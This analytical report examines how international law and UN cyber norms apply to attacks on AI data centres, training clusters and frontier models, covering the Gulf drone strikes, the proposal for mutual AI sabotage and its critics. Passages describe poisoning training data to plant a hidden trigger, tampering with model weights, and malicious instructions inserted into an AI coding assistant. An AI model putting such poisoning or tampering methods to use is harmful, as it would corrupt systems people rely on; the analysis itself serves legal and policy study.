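Norm (f) covers only ICT activity, which excludes drone strikes. Operators guide drones electronically, but if that made a strike ICT activity, the norm would cover almost every modern weapon. The limit concerns the means of attack, so it makes no difference that the buildings were full of computers. If Iranian hackers had helped to locate the buildings, their hacking would have been ICT activity, but the drones would still have done the damage.

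In other respects the UAE strikes fit norm (f) rather well. Iran intentionally damaged infrastructure that banks and government bodies were using to serve the public, so the strikes satisfy the norm's closing words on either reading. If they broke international humanitarian law, they also met the legal condition.

It is unclear whether the UAE or Bahrain had designated the sites as critical infrastructure before the strikes. In September AWS wrote that it had notified "the relevant authorities", but a company might do that whether or not a site was designated. ACLED's *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026) counts data centres as critical in its record of at least 172 attacks on non-military infrastructure in the Gulf between 28 February and 30 July. This label comes from a research group rather than the host states, and ACLED also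 applies it to residential tower blocks.

It is also unclear whether any government cited norm (f) in response to the strikes. On 11 March the UN Security Council voted 13–0 to demand that Iran stop attacking its Gulf neighbours, but the resolution did not mention digital infrastructure, according to an opinion article on NDTV. Iran came closer to doing so when it complained at the Global Mechanism on 21 July, but it did not separate the physical attacks from the cyber ones, and norm (f) covers only cyber attacks. According to the dates in ICT Business, Iran struck the Amazon site at Askar that same day.

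### When a data centre is a lawful target

International humanitarian law applies to the Gulf strikes because Iran's bombardment started an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain, according to Just Security. It also applies to the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, according to another Just Security guide, and so covers the strikes on Tehran. The law binds both sides, whoever started the war.

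The usual statement of these rules is in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, of 1977. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to it, but customary law binds them to the same basic rules. A data centre is a military objective, and so a possible target, only if it passes both parts of a test:

- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an "effective contribution to military action".
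- Destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

A data centre that fails either part of the test is a civilian object, and nobody may attack it. "Use" means what the data centre does now, and "purpose" means what it will do later. It would pass the first part if it stored military intelligence, helped to plan operations or ran a model that selects targets. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon would not be enough, because the data centre itself has to contribute to military action. Under the second part, the military advantage from attacking it must be concrete, though it need not be immediate. UNIDIR and Just Security agree that backups elsewhere do not remove this advantage, but Just Security adds that they reduce it.

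According to Just Security, a data centre does not become a lawful target just because someone once used it to train a military model. Its current or planned use must make attacking it worthwhile. A cluster that finished training a model for an air force last year and now trains only commercial models is a civilian object, but it may be a lawful target if the company is using it to retrain the air force's model during the war.

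In war, a cluster that does no military work has more protection under humanitarian law than under norm (f), because humanitarian law protects civilian objects whether or not they serve the public. A state's designation of a site as critical neither adds to nor reduces this protection. The designation might still matter as evidence, because an attacker who knew of it would struggle to claim that the harm to civilians was unforeseeable.

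A separate Just Security article on the war in Ukraine makes clear that each site must pass the test on its own, so a list of a company's buildings, like Tasnim's, is not enough. The prevailing view is that an attacker must presume a site is civilian if there is doubt. Iran's stated reason for the March strikes, if accurate, therefore counts against Iran, because an attacker must establish a building's military role before attacking it. However, Just Security considers it more likely that Iran attacked because it believed its enemies might be using the sites.

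### A building shared by a bank, a hospital and an air force

Suppose a data centre holds a bank's payment system, a hospital's patient records and a model that an air force is using to choose targets. The air force's use would probably make the whole building a military objective, since the law has no status between civilian and military. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack would still be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

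States and lawyers disagree about whether damage to the bank's and the hospital's servers counts as part of that harm. The United States and Israel hold that it does not if an attacker cannot hit one part of the building without damaging the rest, as with most data centres, because the servers are then part of the military objective. The ICRC and many others hold that an attacker must count damage to the building's civilian parts. Under both views, an attacker must count harm to technicians inside and people living nearby.

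The outages are harder to assess. If patients die because doctors cannot open their records, the deaths count, provided the attacker could have foreseen them. Bank customers' loss of access to their money probably does not count unless it leads to physical harm such as hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether merely stopping a system from working is a form of harm for this purpose, or whether data is an object that an attacker can damage. Under the narrowest answers, the permanent loss of customers' data in the UAE would not count in itself.

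An attacker also has to consider earlier damage to the cloud region. When the first UAE zone failed, the other two took over much of its work. Anyone who understood how Amazon had built the region could have foreseen that losing a second zone would do far more harm than losing the first. It is not known whether Iranian commanders understood this, and cloud companies seldom publish which customers use which building.

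The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. In the ICRC's view, this could mean hitting only the hall with the air force's servers or using a cyber operation to cut off the air force alone. In the American and Israeli view, the attacker does not have to spare the civilian servers inside, but must still consider the people in the building and anything nearby.

The air force and the host state have duties as well, because states must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. Just Security suggests that armed forces could use their own data centres, keep their servers in separate modules or at least avoid sharing with hospitals and banks. South Korea built a dedicated defence data centre, and North Korea's 2017 attack on it did not disrupt civilian services. Moffet and Travers want full physical separation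 and compare shared data centres to a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR leaves open whether the law requires full separation. Separation also has a military drawback, since Israel argues that commercial clouds give it computing power it could not otherwise obtain.

### Were the strikes war crimes?

Moffet and Travers consider the Iranian strikes "likely war crimes". They see no sign that anyone was using the Gulf sites for military AI or planned to. They argue that the attacks might have been indiscriminate even if the sites had been used that way, because a drone cannot pick out the military servers in a shared building. They add that data centres may run transport, electricity and desalination, which would make the civilian harm hard to justify.

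UNIDIR accepts that a data centre with both civilian and military users may be a legitimate target. It reaches no verdict on these strikes, and notes that no public information shows whether the sites were contributing to military operations. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) calls the case for attacking a site that sustains military AI "a serious one", but finds that the public record does not show that these strikes were lawful.

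The strongest legal support for Iran comes from a view that the United States and Israel share. Just Security explains that, on this view, if the sites were hosting military work against Iran, attacking them would be lawful regardless of the damage to civilian servers inside. American practice has helped to make such arguments respectable. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin describe how the United States has played a critical part in expanding attacks on objects with both civilian and military uses, and note that most accounts begin with its bombing of Iraqi power plants and bridges in 1991. Just Security considers a definitive judgment on the Iranian strikes impossible without more information, but states that they were unlawful if the sites had no present or planned military use.

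Moffet and Travers' argument about military use is stronger than their argument about indiscriminate attacks, which draws on the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. In the manual's example, an attacker damages a whole data centre with malware when a more focused cyber weapon was available. A drone operator may not have a more focused weapon. If the whole building is a military objective, a drone strike on it is aimed at a lawful target, and the harm to other tenants is better treated as a matter of proportionality.

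The lack of evidence of military use counts against Iran, because an attacker must presume that a commercial data centre is civilian unless its information indicates otherwise. Iran has published no such information about the March targets that outsiders could check. On the available evidence, the UAE strikes were probably unlawful. War crimes would be harder to prove, because a prosecutor would have to show what Iranian commanders knew and intended, and armed forces do not usually disclose where they run their software. The case over the March damage in Bahrain is weaker still, because Iran may not have been aiming at the data centre.

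Moffet and Travers are more cautious about Tehran. They find too little information to decide whether the strikes there were war crimes, but warn that such strikes risk being indiscriminate and unlawful. The same caution would have been reasonable for the Gulf. If Bank Sepah's data centre was linked to the military only because the bank paid soldiers, the case for bombing it looks weak. One authority that Just Security cites requires a close connection between the object and the fighting. The Pentagon's manual is more permissive, but the attacker would still need a definite military advantage, and delaying soldiers' wages may not provide one. The case for striking the Sharif University site would be stronger if it was running or training models for the armed forces at the time, but civilian AI research would not be enough.

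### The same outage caused by malware

Suppose that, during the same war, Iran had instead disabled the two UAE zones with malware. This would be ICT activity, so norm (f) could apply if the UAE deemed the sites critical and the operation breached one of Iran's legal obligations. The operation could meet the second condition by breaching humanitarian law if the sites were civilian or the harm was excessive. If the sites were lawful targets and the harm was proportionate, Iran would not have broken those rules, though the operation might still be part of an unlawful use of force against the UAE.

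If Iran used malware instead of drones, it might be able to disable one tenant's servers and spare the others, which would make it harder to justify shutting down the hospital. But Iran might also face fewer legal limits, because states disagree about whether disabling computers without physically damaging them is an "attack" under humanitarian law. If it is not, many of the targeting rules do not apply. Norm (f) expressly covers impairing infrastructure as well as damaging it, but it would help the UAE only if the operation also breached some other obligation.

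If Iran did the same thing in peacetime, humanitarian law would not apply, so Iran could not defend the operation by showing that the air force's model made the building a military objective. The UAE would instead have to show a breach of a peacetime rule, such as the ban on intervention in another state's affairs. If it could, and it deemed the sites critical, the operation would be a clear case under norm (f), because the malware would have stopped the public from using banks and government services.

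| Means | During an armed conflict | In peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Drone or bomb | Norm (f) does not apply. Humanitarian law governs the choice of target and the harm to civilians. | Norm (f) does not apply. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force does. |
| Malware | Norm (f) can apply if the operation breaches humanitarian law or another obligation. | Norm (f) can apply if the operation breaches a peacetime obligation. |

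## Cyber sabotage of a training cluster in peacetime

Unlike malware in a cloud region, malware in a cluster that only trains models would not cut anyone off from banks or government services, at least at first. But states may have a stronger motive to sabotage training clusters than to sabotage any other AI facility. In March 2025, three American authors proposed using that motive to keep the peace.

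### The proposal for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a paper about AI that would vastly exceed human ability at nearly every intellectual task. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country with sole control of such AI might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrent, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. They expect its rivals to try to disable the project before either could happen.

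Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under their definition, which Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a state's bid for AI dominance "is met with preventive sabotage by its rivals". The sabotage could range from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present physical attacks as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks.

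The proposal is partly a forecast and partly advice, and Delaney says in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that some of the replies have confused the two. The forecast is that states will threaten one another's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. The advice is about making those threats more predictable. According to Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, states should set out a ladder of increasingly severe sabotage, discuss what would provoke it, and let rivals verify what they are doing. They should also avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The proposal most clearly aims to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers.

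A state that accepts this kind of deterrence should build its training clusters in remote places, away from critical civilian and military infrastructure. A rival could then sabotage them with less loss of life and less risk of starting a war.

Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, roughly estimated the probability of the forecast, assuming that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. They are one researcher's judgments, but they illustrate how someone can think each step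 is likely and still doubt the whole forecast.

### Replies from RAND and others

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied within the month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. In Mazarr's later summary of their argument, the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious moment to attack, and spies are unlikely to report a rival's progress reliably enough to justify starting a war. The three researchers feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The point about hundreds of targets is less convincing against cyber sabotage, which might need to reach only one project, but the problem of timing applies to every kind of attack.

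The RAND paper also doubts that the threat would stop anyone, because a state would lose about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival sabotage it, and so may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a state that carried on would have to spend heavily on defence and would reveal its intentions.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also questioned whether any country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to act, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years.

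They also argue that deterrence does not need exact red lines. They write that American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that no rival has tested exactly where the line is. This example is a little awkward for their argument, because if the United States came to regard its training clusters as critical infrastructure, a rival that sabotaged one would risk the nuclear response they cite as a successful deterrent.

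*Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly concludes that a stable stand-off would require each side to have enough visibility and enough capacity for sabotage.

These conditions are hard to reconcile with norm (g). Under the norm, a state should protect any training cluster it considers critical, but the stand-off works only if rivals can still spy on the cluster and disable it. Delaney makes the conflict explicit when he lists not pursuing the highest level of cyber security among the policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence.

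Later proposals from RAND go in the opposite direction. Mazarr wants the United States and China to make formal commitments not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and to disperse, conceal and defend their AI infrastructure. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would give one country total dominance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient. A commitment not to pre-empt could protect training clusters better than norm (f) does, because it need not depend on whether a cluster serves the public or whether the sabotage breaks another rule.

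### Does a training cluster provide services to the public?

A training cluster arguably does not provide services to the public, because no customer is using the weights it is still training. If sabotage stops the work for a month, no payment fails and no patient waits longer for treatment. On this argument, norm (f) does not cover an operation that only impairs a training cluster. It could still cover one that damages the cluster if the norm's closing words, "to provide services to the public", limit only impairment.

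One possible reply from the host state is that many campuses both train models and answer users' requests. If a company does these in adjacent halls, malware in the shared cooling system could stop both, and the attacker would then have impaired a service to the public. But this reply fails if the sabotage spoils a training run without affecting the hall that serves users. Remote sites that only train models would also have fewer users nearby, which makes sabotage there less dangerous but also harder to bring under norm (f).

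The host state could argue instead that delaying a model delays services to the public, although norm (f) does not mention future services. The argument is stronger if the cluster is retraining a model that hospitals already use, perhaps to correct a dangerous fault, because the delay prolongs a problem in an existing service. It is weakest for the projects that most worry Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, because a company that used AI to design ever more capable AI might keep the results to itself for a long time.

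The host state could designate the cluster as critical infrastructure, but that would not make a private research project a public service. Designation helps most when the sabotage destroys equipment, because the norm against damaging critical infrastructure may apply even if no public service is affected.

The closest precedent is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 after it had wrecked perhaps a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. The plant supplied nothing directly to the public. Iran maintained that the uranium would eventually fuel power stations, while its opponents feared it would be used in a bomb. A training cluster is similar because it produces models that could later serve the public, give their owner a military advantage, or both.

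Stuxnet came before the 2015 norms, but it is still a useful test of them. Norm (f) ends with the words "to provide services to the public". If those words limit only impairment, the norm could cover a new Stuxnet that broke centrifuges, as well as malware that burned out AI chips. If they also limit damage, it would cover neither.

Sabotage that spoiled a training run without breaking any machines would be harder to classify. The company might lose a few days restarting from a saved copy, or discover after months that the model was unusable. A host state could call the ruined model damaged infrastructure, but an attacker could reply that the model was a product of the infrastructure and not part of it.

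### Use of force and intervention

Even if the host state wins the argument about public services, norm (f) applies only if the sabotage breaches international law. The host state must also show that another state was responsible. The UN experts wrote in 2021 that states should substantiate such accusations, and that tracing an operation to a country's territory may not be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out an attack. Even if they are right, the victim would struggle to invoke the law or the norm without such proof.

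The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. In *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, a speech he gave as the UK's attorney general, Wright (2018) judged cyber operations by their effects. He said that if it is unlawful to bring down airliners by bombing an air traffic control tower, it is also unlawful to bring them down by disabling the tower's systems. By the same reasoning, malware that burned out most of a training campus might be a use of force, because a bombing that did the same damage would be. There is no equivalent bombing for malware that only slowed a training run.

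In a 2024 post, the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development by poisoning the data that Chinese models are trained on. They thought this was unlikely to amount to a use of force. They also noted that many people argue Stuxnet was a use of force, but no state has taken that position. If states have not called malware that destroyed machinery a use of force, they seem unlikely to say so about a spoiled training run.

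The Charter also matters because MAIM depends on threats. Norm (f) covers states that conduct or knowingly support cyber activity, so a state does not breach it just by threatening to hack a cluster. But a state that threatened to bomb the cluster could breach the Charter even if it never attacked.

Below the level of force, the main rule is the ban on intervention. An operation violates this ban if it is coercive and concerns a matter the other state is free to decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Corn and Jensen consider the saboteur's intended outcome more important than the act of corrupting data. If the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive China of a protected power, the operation might be coercive. They conclude that carefully designed sabotage could stay within the law.

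This creates a problem for MAIM, because the better sabotage works as a signal, the easier it is to call it unlawful intervention. A spy agency that slows a rival's training run and hopes nobody notices may not be coercing anyone. But Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to communicate discomfort and push the rival towards safer development or an agreement. If the target is a government's own AI programme, that looks much more like an attempt to force a change of policy.

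### Sovereignty and the British difficulty

States disagree most about whether a cyber operation can be unlawful solely because it violates another state's sovereignty. The African Union, which has 55 members, takes the strictest view. Its Peace and Security Council set out its position in a January 2024 statement, which the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE reproduces in *Common position of the African Union (2024)*. The international law blog EJIL: Talk! reports that the Union calls respect for territorial sovereignty a "primary rule". The Union considers "any unauthorized access by a State" into ICT infrastructure on another state's territory unlawful, according to Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024). On this view, a state saboteur breaks the law on entering a training cluster's network, before doing any harm.

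France also treats sovereignty as a rule, and CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)* includes its view that cyberattacks may violate it. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) groups France with the African Union as holding that unauthorised access breaches sovereignty whatever its effects. It places most Western states in a middle group that accepts the rule but looks for physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with the work of government.

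The UK rejects the rule. Wright said in 2018 that current international law does not ban violating territorial sovereignty by cyber means, and the UK Government repeated in 2021 that sovereignty adds no clear prohibition beyond the rule against intervention. In her 2022 speech as attorney general, *International Law in Future Frontiers*, Braverman kept to this position but took a broad view of coercion. She said an operation could be coercive even if it did not force a state into a specific course of action, as long as it took away the state's control over something it was entitled to decide.

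The views lead to quite different results for the same cluster:

| Operation against a cluster that only trains models | African Union | States that look for harmful effects | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Unlawful | Probably lawful | Lawful unless coercive |
| Breaking in to corrupt the training data | Unlawful | Disputed, especially before any harm appears | Lawful unless coercive |
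| Stopping the cluster for a week | Unlawful | Probably unlawful | Lawful unless coercive |
| Burning out the chips | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful if coercive, or if the destruction amounts to force |

Corrupted training data is a particular problem for states that look for effects. As Kurosaki explains, a model can behave normally until a trigger appears, so the victim may be unable to prove any loss of functionality for months or years. The African Union's test avoids this problem if the attacker broke into the cluster. It may not help if the attacker altered public material that the company then collected, because the attacker never entered the company's network.

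The UK can therefore list data centres as critical national infrastructure and still have fewer legal grounds than France to object when another state sabotages one. For some data centres, the British view would easily support an objection. Braverman covered four sectors: energy, essential medical care, economic stability and democratic processes. One of her examples of potentially unlawful conduct was causing hospital computer systems to stop working, which an attack on a data centre that runs those systems could do.

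A training campus does not fit her examples nearly as well. The closest sector is economic stability, where her examples included disrupting monetary policy, tax collection and lending across the economy. Losing one company's next model would be far less disruptive than any of these. Her list was not exhaustive, and she gave the speech more than two years before the UK listed data centres, so a later government could add AI training to it. But that government would still have to explain why the sabotage was coercive, which would be easier if the target were a government programme rather than a private company's project.

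Suppose malware burns out the chips in two identical training clusters, one in France and one in England, and both governments consider their clusters critical infrastructure. If the closing words of norm (f) apply only to impairment, not to damage, France can invoke the norm because it regards such an attack as a violation of its sovereignty. The UK would first have to prove coercion or argue that the damage amounted to a use of force, and the attacker could quote two British attorneys general in support of that requirement.

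The UK could fairly accuse a Chinese or Russian attacker of hypocrisy, since both countries insist on sovereignty online, but that would not mean the attacker had broken a rule that the UK itself accepts. The UK could still impose sanctions or expel diplomats, since such responses do not require the other state to have broken the law, but Kurosaki notes that they may not be enough.

The British had a practical reason for their position, because a rule against unauthorised access would make many operations by GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, unlawful. Kurosaki believes that AI has given states more to lose from this freedom, because they now want legal protection for training clusters and weights against the kinds of intrusion their own agencies carry out. The United States, which hosts many of the world's largest training clusters, has a similar problem. It said in 2021 that cyber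 operations may violate international law "in certain circumstances", but it has not committed itself to sovereignty as a separate rule, leaving unclear whether it considers breaking into a training cluster unlawful.

Kurosaki argues that customary law is moving towards the African Union's position. There is some support for this, since most states that have stated a view accept that sovereignty applies in cyberspace, according to the European Society of International Law. But a state can accept this and still require some harmful effect before it counts an operation as a violation, as most Western states do, so the African Union's stricter position does not yet seem to be settled law.

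### Self-defence, necessity and countermeasures

A state that sabotages a training cluster might admit that this would normally be illegal but claim an excuse. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this when they describe sabotage as self-defence and argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be "an act of war". This is a plausible account of how a frightened government might think, but it is a weak legal argument. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many states extend this to imminent attacks but no further. Training a model is not an attack, even if its owner may later use the model to plan one, and Corn and Jensen consider China's development of AI extremely unlikely to qualify as an actual or imminent attack.

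Hendrycks and Khoja expect that as governments come to understand the danger, norms will become more tolerant of states that disrupt superintelligence projects. That could happen, but it would reverse the trend Kurosaki sees towards treating any unauthorised access as a violation.

Necessity is a narrower plea. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which states and courts widely use, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. Losing control of a superintelligence would certainly be grave, but imminence would be much harder to show because there is no agreed sign that a project has become dangerous. The International Court of Justice has accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent, but only if it is certain and inevitable,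 and few experts would say that about any particular training run.

Hendrycks and Khoja's case for MAIM depends on a recursion lasting months or years, so that rivals have time to respond. But the more time rivals have, the harder it is to claim that sabotage was the only option, because they could also have negotiated. A state also cannot plead necessity if it helped to create the danger, which would count against a country that was racing to build superintelligence itself.

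Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. The main limits Wright set out are that the other state must have committed a wrongful act first, the victim must be confident it has identified the right state, and the response must be necessary and proportionate and must not involve force. A valid countermeasure against a training cluster would fall outside norm (f), since the norms do not limit action that international law allows.

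The requirement of an earlier wrong rules out most sabotage under MAIM, because no general rule of international law forbids a country to train a powerful model. Before Stuxnet, by contrast, the Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran's opponents could therefore point to an obligation it was breaking, although the order did not authorise anyone to attack the plant.

States could create a similar obligation for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to agreements with verification. If states signed a binding treaty against intelligence recursion and one secretly broke it, the others would have an earlier wrongful act to respond to. They might then be able to justify temporarily disabling that state's cluster by cyber means. Destroying it would be harder to defend, because countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible.

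## Frontier models as critical infrastructure

A training cluster matters because of the model it produces, so a government might prefer to protect the model itself, wherever it runs. The 2021 UN guidance does not limit critical infrastructure to physical things, and most people would call payment systems infrastructure even though they consist largely of software. But a model exists both as a file and as a working service, and an attack on one may not harm the other.

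### The file and the service

A company that sells access to a frontier model keeps many copies of the model's weights. Each group of chips that answers users' requests needs one, and the company will normally have others in storage. If an intruder deletes one copy, engineers can restore it from another, and users may notice nothing. To destroy the model, an intruder would have to delete every copy, including the backups, which would be much harder. An intruder who only copies the weights steals them but does not damage the model.

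The public uses a frontier model through a service, and an attacker can stop that service without touching the model's weights, for example by flooding it with fake requests. The service is therefore a better candidate for protection under norm (f) than the weights.

Tampering with the weights affects both, because the service keeps running but may give bad answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the tampering is hard to detect from the answers alone, because a model's output varies anyway. The group also cites a review of 74 studies in health care, aviation and the military, which found that people's oversight gets worse once an automated system has given them an answer. A corrupted model could therefore do a hospital more harm than an outage, since doctors know when a service is down.

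### Four kinds of model

A commercial service such as ChatGPT serves the public, but when it fails, most users suffer only minor setbacks, such as a student finishing an essay later or a programmer writing code by hand. These losses may add up to a large economic cost, but a large number of users does not prove that the service performs a vital function of society. Some users will be doctors or engineers doing urgent work, and the company may not know who they are.

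A model built into a hospital or government service has a better claim to be critical infrastructure, because its vital function is easy to name. For example, *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (2026) reports that some climate services already use large general-purpose models from commercial suppliers. The paper proposes treating core climate data and early warnings as public critical infrastructure and leaving tailored products to the market. Under this approach, the same model could support both a critical flood warning and an ordinary forecast for a ski resort. If another state unlawfully disabled the model by cyber means, norm (f) could apply because of the flood warning.

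If a laboratory uses an unreleased model only for its own research, losing the model is much like losing a training cluster, because no service outside the laboratory stops.

Some models fall between these cases because a company releases them to only a few customers. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this with its Mythos model in 2026. Anthropic has said that an early version of Mythos found thousands of serious software flaws. If the customers include companies that maintain software for power grids, losing such a model might matter more than losing a chatbot with millions of users.

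In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. But they call the danger of depending on foreign models "prospective rather than immediate", because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings.

Models that anyone can download are the hardest for an attacker to take away from their users. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Once many organisations have copies, deleting the original harms none of them. An attacker could put a corrupted version on a popular download site, but that would be an attack on the site and its visitors. A hospital that runs its own copy depends on its own servers, which a government could protect as part of the hospital.

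### The case for protecting models

The simplest argument for treating frontier models as critical infrastructure is that many people use them. When Anthropic objected to a US order against its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it wrote that it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people". In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 64% of US federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. But frequent use is weak evidence of dependence, since people also use search engines and spreadsheets every day and can usually manage without them for a few hours.

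A stronger argument is that essential services are coming to rely on AI. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, exposing them to cyber threats they still struggle to handle. An AI failure at a bank may trigger an unnecessary fraud alert, but the failure of an AI control system at a utility may cut off power or water. Pendleton and his co-authors also expect AI to gradually displace human workers, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails.

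Frontier models also come from few suppliers, so a flaw in one model can affect many users. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that such a flaw could expose banks, government agencies and other critical systems at the same time.

In July 2025, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an attacker slipped malicious instructions into an official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. The attacker tampered with the tool that programmers install, not the model behind it, so the incident is better evidence for protecting how companies deliver AI than for protecting model weights.

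### Substitutes, products and sectors

The main argument against treating a model as critical is that users can switch to another. Several companies sell models of broadly similar ability, and most also offer older versions. Users can also fall back on openly downloadable models, though few hospitals have the chips to run one as large as Kimi K3.

How easily a user can switch models depends on the task. Someone drafting a letter can open a rival's app in a minute. A hospital that has tested one model for reading scans should not replace it overnight with one it has not tested, even if the new model is just as capable. Rival models may also run in the same cloud region, so an attack on that region could disable both.

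Much of the evidence that essential services rely on AI has little to do with frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a US Treasury finding that banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade, so they started long before ChatGPT. Energy companies have also long used machine learning to analyse grid data. Many of these systems are small and specialised, and would keep working if every frontier model went offline. Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, an older policy brief, reported that water, power and pipeline systems made little use of AI of any kind. Pendleton and his co-authors describe a very different situation in 2026, but the opening of their study does not separate frontier models from other AI.

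Critics could also object that a model is a product, not infrastructure. This objection is less persuasive, because essential services can depend on products, as British GP practices found during the CrowdStrike failure of 2024. However, AI companies replace their models every few months, so if a government designated a particular model, hardly anyone might still be using it by the time of an attack. It would make more sense to designate the service, which continues from one model to the next.

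The UN texts give sectors as examples of critical infrastructure, and mention AI systems only as something to keep safe and secure. This does not exclude models, but a host state can more easily argue that a model is critical infrastructure when the model supports a listed sector, because the state can then cite the hospital or power grid that uses it.

Supporters of protecting AI disagree about what needs protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation includes model weights in its proposed AI sector. The American Security Project emphasises data centres and "continuity of compute", meaning that the chips keep running. If the main worry is that chips will stop, protecting the cloud region would address much of it, and no one would have to decide whether a model is infrastructure.

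### Nearly three weeks without Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government unintentionally tested how much people depended on two frontier models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fable was the version for general use and had more safeguards than Mythos, which was for selected customers.

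According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5.21 pm Washington time. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July.

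Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The damage could extend beyond people using chat. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in its advice to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, that companies may have built access to such models into internal tools and autonomous agents, which send requests automatically. But there is no public evidence that a hospital, bank or power company had to stop an essential service because Fable or Mythos was unavailable.

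This counts against calling either model critical at the time, though it was a fairly weak test. Anthropic's other models and those of its rivals kept working, so customers lost only the most capable option. The two models were also new. Anthropic had unveiled the early version of Mythos in April and released Fable later, so customers had at most about two months to build anything essential on Fable. The effects could have been much worse if every Anthropic model had disappeared or several companies' models had failed together.

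The order was also a real case of a company's home government making it cut off foreign users, which norm (f) does little to address. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without their own frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control and keep openly downloadable models in reserve. These measures would also help after a cyber attack on a supplier.

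### Chatbot and cloud outages

Ordinary outages show what happens when a service stops without warning for a shorter time. ChatGPT had problems on three days within one week in late 2026. The longest disruption, on 25 November, is recorded in *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (IsAIDownNow, 2026), a page from a website that tracks AI services. The same website recorded a shorter disruption on 30 November. On 1 December, OpenAI quickly found a possible cause and deployed a fix, Schenck reported that afternoon in *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT service disruption. Here's what's happening* (2026).

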